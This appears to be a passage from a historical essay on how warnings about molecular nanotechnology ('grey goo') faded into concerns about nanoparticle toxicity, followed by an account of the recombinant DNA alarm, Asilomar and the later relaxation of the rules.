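An earlier proposal would have had the council study molecular manufacturing. In the final text, available on the government's publishing site govinfo, Congress instead asked whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible for making materials and devices. Self-assembly is the tendency of molecules to form ordered structures unaided, as water does when it freezes, and nobody doubted that it was possible. Mark Modzelewski of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, said neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi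 notions", according to the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*.

The other study was to consider standards and strategies for the responsible development of nanotechnology. Its topics included self-replicating nanoscale machines, their release into natural environments, and encryption, all of which the Foresight guidelines also cover. Congress therefore asked for advice on controlling self-replicating machines but declined to ask whether anyone could build them. Advocates of molecular manufacturing cared most about that question and lost on it, but part of their warning had entered federal law.

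Critics objected at once. Nanotechnology Now's *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2004) warned that the country might be taken by surprise. An article in The New Atlantis (2004), a journal of technology and politics, argued that lawmakers who spoke of nanotechnology's industrial potential had molecular manufacturing in mind, whatever the industry said. On that view, Congress was funding nanotechnology because of what Drexler had promised, while the recipients denied that it could be done. The article also claimed that no one had sustained a scientific case against Drexler since 1992. That is a fair reply to those who called his design impossible, but it is weak evidence that the design would work, since nobody has tried to build it.

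### The British review and the physicist's objection

The British government had commissioned its own study in 2003 from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003), a report on one of the study's workshops, recorded that many participants thought self-replicating nanorobots were "likely to be physically impossible". The final report, published in July 2004, discussed grey goo in an annex and focused its recommendations on nanoparticles, a hazard people could already encounter.

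A month later, the physicist Richard Jones made a more careful objection than Smalley's in *The future of nanotechnology*, an article in Physics World. He thought Drexler's machines broke no physical law, but that their design ignored how differently matter behaves at that size, at least in water and at ordinary temperatures. Viscosity overwhelms momentum, so a tiny submarine could not coast. Water molecules would constantly strike it and shake its moving parts, making close mechanical tolerances very hard to achieve. Surfaces attract one another so strongly that the submarine would probably stick to the first surface it touched.

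Living cells use these effects. Their components find one another through random motion, stick together because surfaces attract, and do work by changing shape. Jones concluded that engineers who want nanoscale machines should borrow from biology and use soft materials. He considered Drexler's rigid gears and bearings "the least likely to deliver results" of the available approaches.

On this reading, scientists disowned grey goo mainly because the vision behind it was poor science, and the sociology of the NNI mattered less. Jones also argued that a replicator able to overrun the biosphere would have to be better adapted to the Earth than life is after billions of years of evolution. He thought building one was unrealistic for at least twenty years and probably much longer, and more than twenty years later nobody has come close.

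Jones's physical objections apply more strongly to grey goo than to Drexler's factory. A foraging replicator would have to work outdoors, in water, among the surfaces and collisions he described. A factory could keep its machinery sealed and dry, although its parts would still vibrate with heat and its surfaces could still seize. The argument from evolution is weaker. Introduced species and new diseases do great damage without being better adapted than life in general, because local organisms have no defence against them. A replicator built from materials that no predator can digest might have the same advantage. But someone would first have to build one that could survive outdoors, where Jones's physical objections are strongest.

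### Drexler's factory without the goo

Drexler had by then broken with the scenario himself. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* in the Institute of Physics journal *Nanotechnology*.

Phoenix and Drexler kept the exponential doubling of the 1986 design, but in their version factories make the copies, rather than free-standing microscopic machines. Tiny fixed devices make small parts, larger arms join these into bigger ones, and the final product can be a second factory. The devices cannot move about, feed on natural materials or evolve, and they depend on supplied power and prepared chemicals. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, described the factory as a bulky box with a fan, small rubber feet and as much mobility as a desktop printer.

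Phoenix and Drexler argued that industry has no reason to build free-living replicators if the factory is simpler and more efficient, so it will not produce one by accident while making something useful. They thought building one deliberately would be difficult and bring little reward. They still wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-copying machine, but they expected non-replicating weapons to be the larger problem because these would be easier to make and would attract military money.

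The publicity went further than Phoenix and Drexler's paper. The journal's publisher announced that Drexler had slain the myths of grey goo. Drexler then complained that an Australian newspaper had reported him as saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and, two sentences later, as warning of powerful new weapons. The announcement that molecular manufacturing needs no self-replicating machines is easy to misread. A factory that can build another factory does copy itself, though people supply the materials, and Drexler's second letter to Smalley had claimed this ability. Phoenix and Drexler had given up only on machines that could copy themselves unaided in the wild.

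In engineering terms, Phoenix and Drexler's paper was a refinement. Drexler said that researchers in his field had begun discarding small self-replicating systems more than ten years earlier, and *Nanosystems*, which described desktop factories in 1992, supports him. The Foresight guidelines and Freitas had taken much the same position in 2000, so Phoenix and Drexler did not need Smalley's chemical arguments to reach it.

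Foresight's change of emphasis looks like a retreat. According to Granqvist and Laurila, Drexler and Peterson stressed that the organisation would have to play down self-replication if it wanted people to take it seriously. In January 2004 Peterson told readers of Foresight's newsletter to expect a shift towards the beneficial uses of molecular nanotechnology. Drexler still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits without the dangers, but he wished he had avoided the alliterative name "grey goo" and had described the factory sooner. He called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" while maintaining that it did not violate physical law.

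The incentive argument applies to companies and careful governments, but not to someone who wants destruction for its own sake, and such people were central to Joy's fear of small groups with great power. Phoenix and Drexler relied on technical difficulty and a legal ban to guard against them.

### The 2006 verdict

Congress had asked whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing materials and devices. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) quickly answered that it was, and that manufacturers already used it for both. The council's committee then chose to consider the broader question of whether anyone could manufacture complex systems with molecular precision.

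The committee cited experiments relevant to the argument about fingers. Researchers had used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry out every elementary step of a simple organic reaction. Others had covered silicon with a single layer of hydrogen, removed chosen hydrogen atoms with the tip, and used the gaps to control where further reactions took place. In 2004 an Australian group used this method to place single phosphorus atoms at selected sites in a silicon crystal. The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning matter at the atomic scale. It calculated that if the smallest feature in mass production, then 90 nanometres, kept halving every five years, industry would reach atomic dimensions in about forty years. It added that silicon transistors would stop working before then, so companies might have no reason to keep shrinking features.

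The committee saw a "gulf" between these slow, difficult experiments and the popular picture of cheap factories building computers or houses from molecules. Such factories would need very high speed, near-perfect energy efficiency and extremely few errors. If a machine misplaced one atom in a billion on average, its chance of building a perfect copy of a billion-atom object, the size Drexler had assumed for his replicator, would be (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹), or about 37%. Designers can tolerate or correct some errors, but they first need to know how many to expect.

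The committee concluded that theorists could calculate the reactions, error rates, speeds and efficiencies of such systems, but that no one could yet reliably predict what engineers would eventually attain. It did not endorse Smalley's claim that they could never be built or accept Drexler's calculations as a forecast. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the long-term theory.

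## What replaced the warning, and where the warners went

By the time the National Research Council reported its conclusions in 2006, most public argument about nanotechnology had moved to another danger. Companies were selling materials made of particles less than 100 nanometres across, and toxicologists knew little about what such particles do in the lungs. The danger was to workers and customers, so warnings about it were not catastrophic-risk warnings. But toxicologists could test for it in animals straight away, which nobody could do with grey goo.

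### From goo to particles

The ETC Group took up the new hazard early, asking governments in *The Big Down* to declare an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. It argued that regulators saw no need to examine nanoscale versions of familiar chemicals, although a material's properties change at that size. Semiconductor Digest (2003) reported that the group also wanted to stop all research on molecular manufacturing.

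By March 2003 the ETC Group had dropped its warning about grey goo. *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* (Phillips, 2003) reported that the group now saw the real threat as "green goo", made of engineered living material. Its director, Pat Mooney, argued that yeast and fungi already copy themselves, so nobody needs to invent a machine that does. In April the group cited a toxicologist's review of ultrafine particles and asked for a moratorium on the use of synthetic nanoparticles, including in laboratories.

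Some of the scientists who had dismissed self-replicating robots took the risks of nanoparticles seriously. The chemist Vicki Colvin told Phillips that such machines were nothing to worry about, but she agreed that the group's concerns about nanomaterials in the environment were valid. She thought that about 10% of nanotechnology spending should go to toxicology. Smalley saw no need for special vigilance, since industry had introduced many new materials over the previous century.

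The next dispute was over how much the American government was spending on nanotechnology risk research. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a Washington group with money from the Pew Charitable Trusts, checked the federal list of risk studies for 2006 and reported the results in *Europe Spends Nearly Twice as Much as U.S. on Nanotech Risk Research* (2008). It judged 62 studies highly relevant to health and safety and put their cost at $13 million, or 0.9% of a $1.4 billion research budget. The government's own figure was $37.7 million, or 2.7%. European countries were spending nearly $24 million.

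Andrew Maynard, the project's chief science adviser, said the government was counting general research on nanomaterials as if it answered direct questions about harm. Draft legislation from Bart Gordon, who chaired the House science committee, would have reserved at least 10% of the budget, or about $150 million a year, for environmental, health and safety research, but the minimum never became law.

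### Long fibres in mice

Carbon nanotubes, which are very strong, conductive rolled sheets of carbon atoms, drew the most concern. Like asbestos fibres, they are thin, stiff and durable. Asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the membrane around the lungs, and long fibres are far more dangerous than short ones. In 2008 Craig Poland of the University of Edinburgh and his colleagues tested whether the same was true of nanotubes.

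Jaurand, Renier and Daubriac (2009) describe the experiment in *Mesothelioma*. Poland's team injected 50 micrograms of material into each mouse's abdominal cavity, whose lining resembles that of the chest. They tested two samples of long nanotubes, one of short nanotubes and one of tangled nanotubes, and compared them with long and short fibres of brown asbestos and with carbon black, a soot-like powder. After 24 hours and after seven days, they checked fluid washed from the cavity for inflammation and the diaphragm for damage.

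Only the long nanotubes and the long asbestos caused inflammation and granulomas, which are clumps of immune cells around material they cannot digest. Carbon black, which is also carbon, caused neither, so the fibres' shape mattered more than their chemistry. Immune cells called macrophages cannot stretch around a fibre longer than about 15 to 20 micrometres, according to *Asbestos, carbon nanotubes and the pleural mesothelium*. When they fail to swallow a fibre, they keep releasing chemicals that inflame the tissue.

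The experiment did not test most of the steps by which nanotubes might cause disease in people. Yong (2008), in *Carbon nanotubes could behave like asbestos*, pointed out that the researchers had injected the fibres into a place that inhaled nanotubes might never reach. Seven days was also too short to show whether cancer would follow.

Takagi and colleagues, in *Dose-dependent mesothelioma induction by intraperitoneal administration of multi-wall carbon nanotubes* (2012), injected cancer-prone mice with one of three doses of nanotubes and watched them for a year. Lethal mesotheliomas developed in 17 of the 20 mice that received 30 micrograms and in 4 of the 20 that received 3 micrograms. Kanno (2025), in *Carcinogenicity assessment*, reviews a two-year study in which rats breathed nanotubes. A few developed lung cancer and none developed mesothelioma. The absence of mesothelioma is weak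 reassurance, because inhaled asbestos also causes little mesothelioma in rats. Kanno adds that tangled nanotubes have since caused cancer when researchers put them into rats' lungs, although the tangled sample in Poland's study had looked harmless after a week in mice.

No government adopted the moratorium the ETC Group wanted. The measures that followed were narrower, and many were only advice. In 2013 NIOSH, the American agency for research on workplace health, recommended in *Current Intelligence Bulletin 65* that employers keep nanotubes and nanofibres below one microgram per cubic metre of air, averaged over an eight-hour day, but this limit has no legal force. The European Union requires cosmetics makers to mark nanoscale ingredients on the label, and France requires companies to register the nanomaterials they make or import.

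Japan has no legal restrictions on nanomaterials. Kanno says that large Japanese companies responded to the animal studies by keeping nanotubes out of products that might release them, and that this prevented a repeat of the asbestos disaster. That may be right, but it is difficult to prove because nobody knows how many cancers would otherwise have occurred. Kanno also worries that firms in other industries have recently started handling similar fibres without realising that they may be carcinogenic.

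Nanoparticle toxicity replaced grey goo as the subject that regulators and journalists discussed. Researchers could test the new warning by giving animals a measured dose of a sample and comparing the effects with a known disease, and within five years of the ETC Group's report they had run an experiment that could have proved it wrong. The animal studies do not bear on whether a foraging replicator could exist, but people could easily mistake evidence about toxicity for an answer about grey goo.

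### The trillion-dollar forecast

Promoters and critics of nanotechnology relied on the same forecasts. A 2002 projection put the market above $1 trillion by 2015, and the ETC Group repeated the figure in its call for a moratorium. Jim Thomas, one of the group's managers, predicted that nanotechnology would attract more interest and controversy than biotechnology by 2005 and decide profits in virtually every industry by 2010, and that whoever controlled it would be "the ruling force in the world economy" by 2015. His first prediction failed within two years, and the others fail on any ordinary reading. The ETC Group distrusted the industry but accepted its sales forecast because the forecast made the warning more urgent, as Brown's account of hype and risk would predict.

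The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Federal Nanotech Risk Research Plan Still Comes Up Short* cited a larger projection, that companies would incorporate nanotechnology into $2.6 trillion worth of products by 2014. A figure like this appears to include the whole price of any product with a nanoscale ingredient, so a car with a nanoparticle coating would add its full price. Nobody can say clearly whether such a forecast came true.

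Investors were more cautious than the forecasters. Nanosys, a Californian company, planned to sell shares to the public in 2004, and many people in the industry saw the sale as a test of whether ordinary investors would invest in nanotechnology. The company withdrew the offering. It later supplied quantum dots, tiny crystals whose colour depends on their size, for television screens. *The Big Downturn?*, published by the campaign group ETC Group in December 2010, described a soft market and an increasingly nervous industry.

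Public money held up much better. By early 2011 governments worldwide had spent more than $50 billion on nanotechnology and were adding about $10 billion a year, according to the ETC Group. In the United States, the NNI began with about $500 million. The 2025 budget request was just over $2.2 billion, bringing the total since 2001 to a little over $45 billion, according to the essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*.

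According to the same essay, nanotechnology succeeded after the field stopped using the name. Google searches for "nanotechnology" have fallen for two decades. Over that time, quantum dots went into televisions and won their discoverers the 2023 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and lipid nanoparticles, microscopic droplets of fat, carried the genetic material in the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna Covid-19 vaccines. The essay also includes computer chips, whose features are now nanometres across, but this is a stretch because chipmakers were shrinking circuits long before the NNI and would have continued without it. Still, researchers who had promised machines produced materials instead, and they were not publicly held to account for the difference.

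The idea of dangerous nanobots survived in rumour. During the pandemic, seventeen years after Smalley complained that Drexler's circle had scared children with nanobots, some people thought the vaccines contained them. Reuters published a fact check explaining that the vaccines did not use "nanorobotic technology".

### Where the warners went

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded to study the dangers of molecular manufacturing, opposed the ETC Group's moratorium. According to Nanotechnology Now, it argued in February 2003 that a worldwide shutdown would drive research underground and create a dangerous black market. Its founders were still making the older warning in *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* (Phoenix and Treder, 2008), where they argued that ordinary nanomaterials pose no new class of danger and that the catastrophic risks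 come mainly from the misuse of molecular manufacturing. Because they had kept to that subject, they were left with a small organisation and a message that regulators had stopped discussing.

This field was small, as its finances show. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), lists 2013 income of $814,135 for the Foresight Institute and $2,194 for the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. No figure was available for a third specialist group, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. The NNI's 2015 budget was more than $1.5 billion, none of it for a focused effort to build Drexler's factory.

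The Foresight Institute survived by broadening its work beyond nanotechnology. Richard Jones, the physicist who had criticised Drexler's designs in 2004, spoke at one of its weekend meetings in 2005. In *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, a review of a 2025 book on Silicon Valley's ideas about the future, he recalls an audience that expected nanotechnology to end ageing and disease, and expected machines to merge with or surpass humanity. Nanotechnology was already one part of a larger set of hopes. The institute still supports work on molecular machines and now also runs programmes on AI safety, neurotechnology and longevity.

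Jones traces a similar shift among the people who worried. Blogs that formed around these hopes in the 2000s, such as Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, produced a movement that began to examine how the arrival of superhuman machines might go wrong. Jones disapproves, and cites the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's argument that extreme scenarios distract from present problems. In nanotechnology, though, concern about particles had largely replaced the extreme scenario by then.

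Drexler moved in the same direction without abandoning nanotechnology. He worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, and in 2019 it published his 210-page report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that general intelligence could come from many separate services, each with a limited task, including services that develop other AI systems. Many people who worried about AI had instead pictured a single system that improves itself and pursues its own goals. Like his fixed factory, Drexler's proposal keeps the powerful capability and removes the independent agent. In 2024 a free program for designing molecular structures appeared under his name.

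Some official warners lost their posts. Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution published a report on nanomaterials in 2008. According to *The Big Downturn?*, the environment secretary announced in July 2010 that she was abolishing the commission to help reduce the deficit.

### Experts who still believed it

Catastrophe researchers kept rating nanotechnology as a major threat after newspapers had lost interest. In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute handed out an informal questionnaire at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median estimates of the chance of each kind of disaster before 2100.

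| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Participants rated nanotechnology weapons and AI as equally likely to cause extinction, ahead of every other cause, and thought the weapons more likely than AI to kill a million people. Their median estimate for extinction from all causes was 19%. They put the extinction risk from a nanotechnology accident at a tenth of the risk from nanotechnology weapons, in line with Phoenix and Drexler's 2004 argument. They had dropped the accidental grey goo scenario but still considered the technology behind it dangerous.

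Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take these results "with a grain of salt". People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are likely to take such risks seriously, and the survey results excluded blank answers, although some may have meant zero. The participants were also judging a period of 92 years, so a decade of slow progress gave them little reason to change their minds. Their view could as easily have been a considered judgement about the long run as a belief they had failed to update.

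Seven years later, Open Philanthropy reviewed atomically precise manufacturing, the name Drexler now preferred for his factory. It was much less alarmed, though not because anyone had refuted the idea. The review was brief and relied mainly on conversations with five people, including Drexler and Phoenix. Its author, Nick Beckstead, disclosed that he had worked with Drexler at Oxford.

Open Philanthropy worried most about weapons. A factory that could copy itself and turn common materials into almost anything modern industry makes would let a state or a small group mass-produce arms cheaply. Beckstead guessed that drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium would be among the worst. Phoenix thought somebody would probably try to make grey goo eventually, but he and Drexler expected other dangers to come first.

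Drexler and Phoenix thought a factory powerful enough to be dangerous might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three, including Jones, expected it to take longer. That decade has passed without the investment or the agreement, so the forecast is untested. The interviewees agreed that anyone watching the field closely would be very unlikely to be surprised, unless a government developed the technology in secret. Open Philanthropy concluded that the technology "does not yet pose a significant risk". It also thought policy work might achieve little until scientists agreed on whether the factory was feasible.

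Later assessments are similar. The careers-advice group 80,000 Hours, in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (first published in 2022), considers the potential dangers significant but less urgent because so little money is going into the technology. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, describe a field still in its early stages, where older, speculative papers often dominate the literature. Jones sees "close to zero progress" towards Drexler's version since 2005.

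### Impossible, unfunded or not yet

The evidence does not establish Smalley's claim that the machines can never exist, so it does not show that the warning faded because it was false. Open Philanthropy knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation of their feasibility, and the people it consulted generally thought some form of the technology was plausible in principle. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham and a self-described sceptic, thought it would work only for a limited range of materials. Drexler has also narrowed his claim. He told Open Philanthropy that his proposed factory does not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object, so some of the old objections no longer apply.

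Drexler's supporters blame money and politics. The engineer Josh Hall says that the scientific establishment shut out Drexler's approach, and that $1 billion a year for a decade would have made it work. This view has some merit. Jones, who disagrees with Drexler on much of the science, thinks American scientists treated Drexler unfairly, and Drexler told Open Philanthropy that disagreement over feasibility was stalling progress.

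Jones replies that American academic politics has little influence in Europe, Japan, Korea or China, and that one of these places would have built the machines if money were the only obstacle. This answers the charge of conspiracy well but is a weaker argument that the machines are infeasible. Scientists there read the same journals and probably shared the same doubts, so their failure to try is not independent evidence that trying would fail.

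The gap between Drexler's proposal and what laboratories could do is better evidence. When two IBM researchers spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1989, the work took 22 hours at four degrees above absolute zero. They placed one atom about every 38 minutes, more than two billion times slower than the rate Drexler had proposed for a single assembler arm. The IBM team was not trying to be fast, and laboratories have improved since, but a gap that large would have made investors hesitate whatever Smalley had said. Jones told Open Philanthropy that progress had been slow mainly because the science is hard, though he accepted that ambitious and uncertain projects struggle to win grants.

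The third possibility is that the technology will come, but much later than Drexler and Joy expected. Research on DNA structures and on moving atoms with microscopes continues. But an advocate could say "not yet" with equal confidence in 2006, 2026 and 2066, unless they also name the intermediate results to expect along the way.

Difficulty and lack of money probably reinforced each other. Funders avoided a project that most chemists thought hopeless, and without funding nobody produced demonstrations that might have changed the chemists' minds. Which obstacle mattered more affects how safe the present quiet is. If it was money, a rich government or company could revive both the technology and the warning within years. If it is the science, as the slow experiments suggest, a large budget would bring progress on the first steps, and observers would have time to notice.

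## Recombinant DNA and the human genome: one warning tested, another written into law

Nobody could build self-copying nanomachines to test the warning about them, but the molecular biologists who raised an alarm about their own work in the early 1970s could already make the organisms they feared. Within ten years, researchers had tested parts of the danger in the laboratory, and the American government had relaxed most of the rules adopted in response to the alarm.

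Sequencing the human genome relied on the same techniques, but the worries it raised were about social harms rather than catastrophes. The main ones were that employers and insurers would discriminate based on people's genes and that parents would design their children. Congress passed a law against genetic discrimination in 2008, and the worry about designed children returned in 2018, when the first gene-edited babies were born.

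### A gut bacterium with foreign genes

Making recombinant DNA became much easier in 1972, when Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends. Any two pieces cut with it will stick together, whatever organisms they come from. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford University used the enzyme to join two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, and put the combined plasmid into the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*).

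Biologists used E. coli because they knew it well, but it also lives in the human gut. A bacterium might receive a gene for a toxin or for antibiotic resistance, or DNA from a virus that causes tumours. It could then leave the laboratory on someone's hands, settle in people's intestines, and spread from person to person or pass its plasmid to the bacteria already there. An epidemic would have required every one of these steps, and in 1973 nobody knew how likely any of them was.

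The worry started in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the hybrid into E. coli. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object to using "a bug that grows in your gut" (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991). Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the E. coli step.

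Berg also arranged a meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973. SV40 had contaminated some early polio vaccine, but the scientists at the meeting found no sign of extra cancer among the millions who had received it. Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be worth accepting to control cancer. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, could not accept this because the victims might have had no part in the research. Watson later became one of the harshest critics of the people who worried about the risks.

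In a July 1974 letter, a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Berg and including Watson asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strains did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The pause covered only these experiments, and the committee called for an international meeting early the next year to review it. According to Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, scientists everywhere observed the pause.

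### Matching containment to a guess

The meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. About 150 people attended, mostly molecular biologists, with some lawyers. Sixteen journalists also came, on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended.

Two British bacteriologists presented evidence that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of E. coli, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The strain came from a patient at Stanford in the 1920s and had lived in laboratories ever since. According to Fredrickson, the working group on plasmids had also considered how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but the debate moved too fast for anyone to reflect on the group's calculations.

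Watson called for an end to the pause, and Maxine Singer, a biochemist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), asked what had changed in six months. The British biologist Sydney Brenner pressed for what he called biological containment, in which researchers would seal the laboratory and also use bacteria and plasmids that could not survive outside it.

The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out the resulting scheme, which required stricter containment for experiments with higher estimated risk.

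| Containment | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses, mammals or birds into bacteria | Gloves, reduced air pressure, weakened bacteria |
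| High | Work that might create a severe hazard to people or the environment | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The organisers admitted that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They rated mammalian DNA as riskier than DNA from cold-blooded animals because it seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The guess was reasonable, but nobody had measured the risk. The organisers also ruled out cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes or DNA containing toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria able to make harmful products.

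On the last morning the participants voted on the provisional text, and only four or five opposed it, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had warned that the recommendations might become law. The next day an NIH committee adopted the text as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, and in June 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines.

Only experiments could show whether the work was dangerous, but the rules restricted those experiments. *Trust in Science*, a 2017 paper on the ban on editing human embryos, describes Asilomar's answer as a two-step approach, in which scientists first stop and then study the hazard under containment. This works only if the containment is good enough to make the study safe. The fear here was that the organisms would escape, so a sealed room and a weakened bacterium addressed it directly.

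### Falmouth and the mice

About fifty specialists, many in infectious disease and gut bacteria, met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 to discuss whether E. coli K-12 could cause an epidemic. After half a century in culture, the strain had lost surface structures that help wild E. coli settle in the gut. When volunteers swallowed it, it usually disappeared within days. Researchers had also tried and failed to make it harmful by adding genes linked to disease. A bacterium needs many properties working together to cause an epidemic, and one piece of foreign DNA was very unlikely to supply them all.

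The participants agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. This ruled out a step the worst scenario required, but left open whether a laboratory worker might fall ill or a plasmid might reach a hardier bacterium. Some participants worried that outsiders would take the finding about epidemics to mean that the research was safe, and many people did.

The NIH also commissioned an experiment led by the virologists Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe. They chose polyoma, a virus that can infect mice at a tiny dose. They joined its complete genome to a plasmid and put it into a weakened strain of K-12 that could not grow without a nutrient missing from the gut. If bacteria could deliver a working virus to an animal, this experiment should have detected it. The researchers fed the live bacteria to some mice, injected them into others, and later tested the animals'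 blood for antibodies to polyoma. The rules required the highest level of containment, so the researchers had to wait for a suitable laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland.

Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral genome infected no mice by either route. When the researchers cut the viral DNA back out of the plasmid, it was still infectious, so it had not been damaged. The genome was harmless because it stayed inside the plasmid and the bacterium.

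The results, published in 1979, were not entirely reassuring. When the researchers inserted two copies of the genome end to end, the purified recombinant DNA could infect mice by injection, although far more weakly than the virus itself. Critics said this was a new way for viral DNA to cause infection and accused the NIH of playing it down. They had a point, but this route required a needle and purified DNA, while the original fear was that people would swallow a living bacterium. The experiment also tested only one virus in one weakened host, so it was good evidence about the work most laboratories were doing but much weaker evidence about other microbes.

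### Looser rules, failed bills and Genentech

Politicians became alarmed about recombinant DNA as scientists were calming down. In the summer of 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on research at Harvard and MIT. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* describes a protest sign at the hearing that read "No recombination without representation!" A citizen-led review board then spent months drafting local guidelines, and the city allowed the research under rules somewhat stricter than the NIH's.

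Fredrickson, then director of the NIH, was the first witness before the health subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives on 17 March 1977 (*Bills H.R. 4759, H.R. 3191 and H.R. 4232*, 1977). Senator Edward Kennedy proposed an independent national commission to regulate the research, then withdrew his support that autumn. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills over a few years, and none passed.

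Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and the Falmouth result gave them an argument. Berg told Congress in October 1977 that he had changed his assessment of the risks and that legislation would delay useful research. *Historical Overview of Nucleic Acid Biotechnology* links the rise and fall of official interest in regulation to changing perceptions of risk, and these dates fit that account. But the experts who offered reassurance also had an interest in avoiding regulation, so politicians could not easily tell how much that interest influenced their advice.

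The NIH rules loosened more slowly. Fredrickson dates the first substantial relaxation to the end of 1978, nearly four years after Asilomar. In *Interview with Dr. Maxine F. Singer* (Yanow, 1979), Singer explained that the revised rules included a procedure for changing them further, which the original rules lacked. In 1980 and 1981 the NIH reduced the requirements for most K-12 work and then exempted much of it. A proposal to make the remaining rules voluntary failed in 1982, so institutions with NIH funding still had to comply.

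Investors became enthusiastic after most of this had happened. Boyer had founded Genentech with the venture capitalist Robert Swanson in 1976, and its scientists had made human insulin in bacteria by 1978. On 14 October 1980 the company sold shares to the public at $35. The price passed $80 within an hour and closed at about $71, although Genentech had no product of its own on the market. American regulators approved the first genetically engineered insulin two years later.

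Commercial hopes may have encouraged politicians to accept reassuring evidence, and by the late 1970s some leading biologists had a financial interest in looser rules. But the Falmouth meeting and the mouse experiment came before the share offering, and their results did not depend on anyone's investment. In April 1981 The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* reported that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had found the early fears of escaped microbes mostly ill-founded.

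### Did the warners overreact?

Watson regretted signing the 1974 letter, and Time's *Doomsday* quoted him calling critics of the research "kooks" and "incompetents". His case against the caution rests on the evidence that K-12 was harmless and on the drawbacks of caution, which included delayed experiments, expensive laboratories and years of political trouble. Fredrickson describes half a decade of recriminations and notes that scientists put their freedom to run their own affairs at risk by restricting themselves.

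Berg was less certain during the dispute than he sounded later. In a March 1977 television interview, according to the Science History Institute's magazine Distillations, he called speaking out "the right thing to do" at the time but did not know whether he would do it again. In December 1979 he told Fredrickson that the group would probably have raised the issue differently if it had known that nearly everyone would use K-12 and how safe that system would prove.

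By 1995 Berg and Singer accepted that those who had seen no risk were correct. Researchers had carried out millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. Berg and Singer still defended the earlier caution, arguing that scientists' openness about the uncertainty had made officials willing to adopt strict rules that could be loosened as knowledge grew, and that the country had avoided restrictive legislation as a result.

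The claim about legislation is the weakest part of the scientists' defence, because their own warning had helped to provoke the bills. Perhaps Congress would have acted later, and more harshly, if it had learned of the hazard from a whistle-blower or an accident, but nobody can check that. The claim that caution taught them something is stronger, because researchers developed weakened bacteria and ran safety experiments that they might never have done without the alarm. The scientists were wrong about the danger, but a short pause was not unreasonable in 1974, because nobody yet had the Falmouth evidence in an agreed form.

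The scientists who gave the warnings did not suffer professionally as Drexler did. Berg shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1980, and Singer later became president of the Carnegie Institution. They were leading practitioners whose competence nobody doubted, and when the evidence changed, they said publicly that they had changed their minds. It also helped that the technology worked, because they shared in its success.

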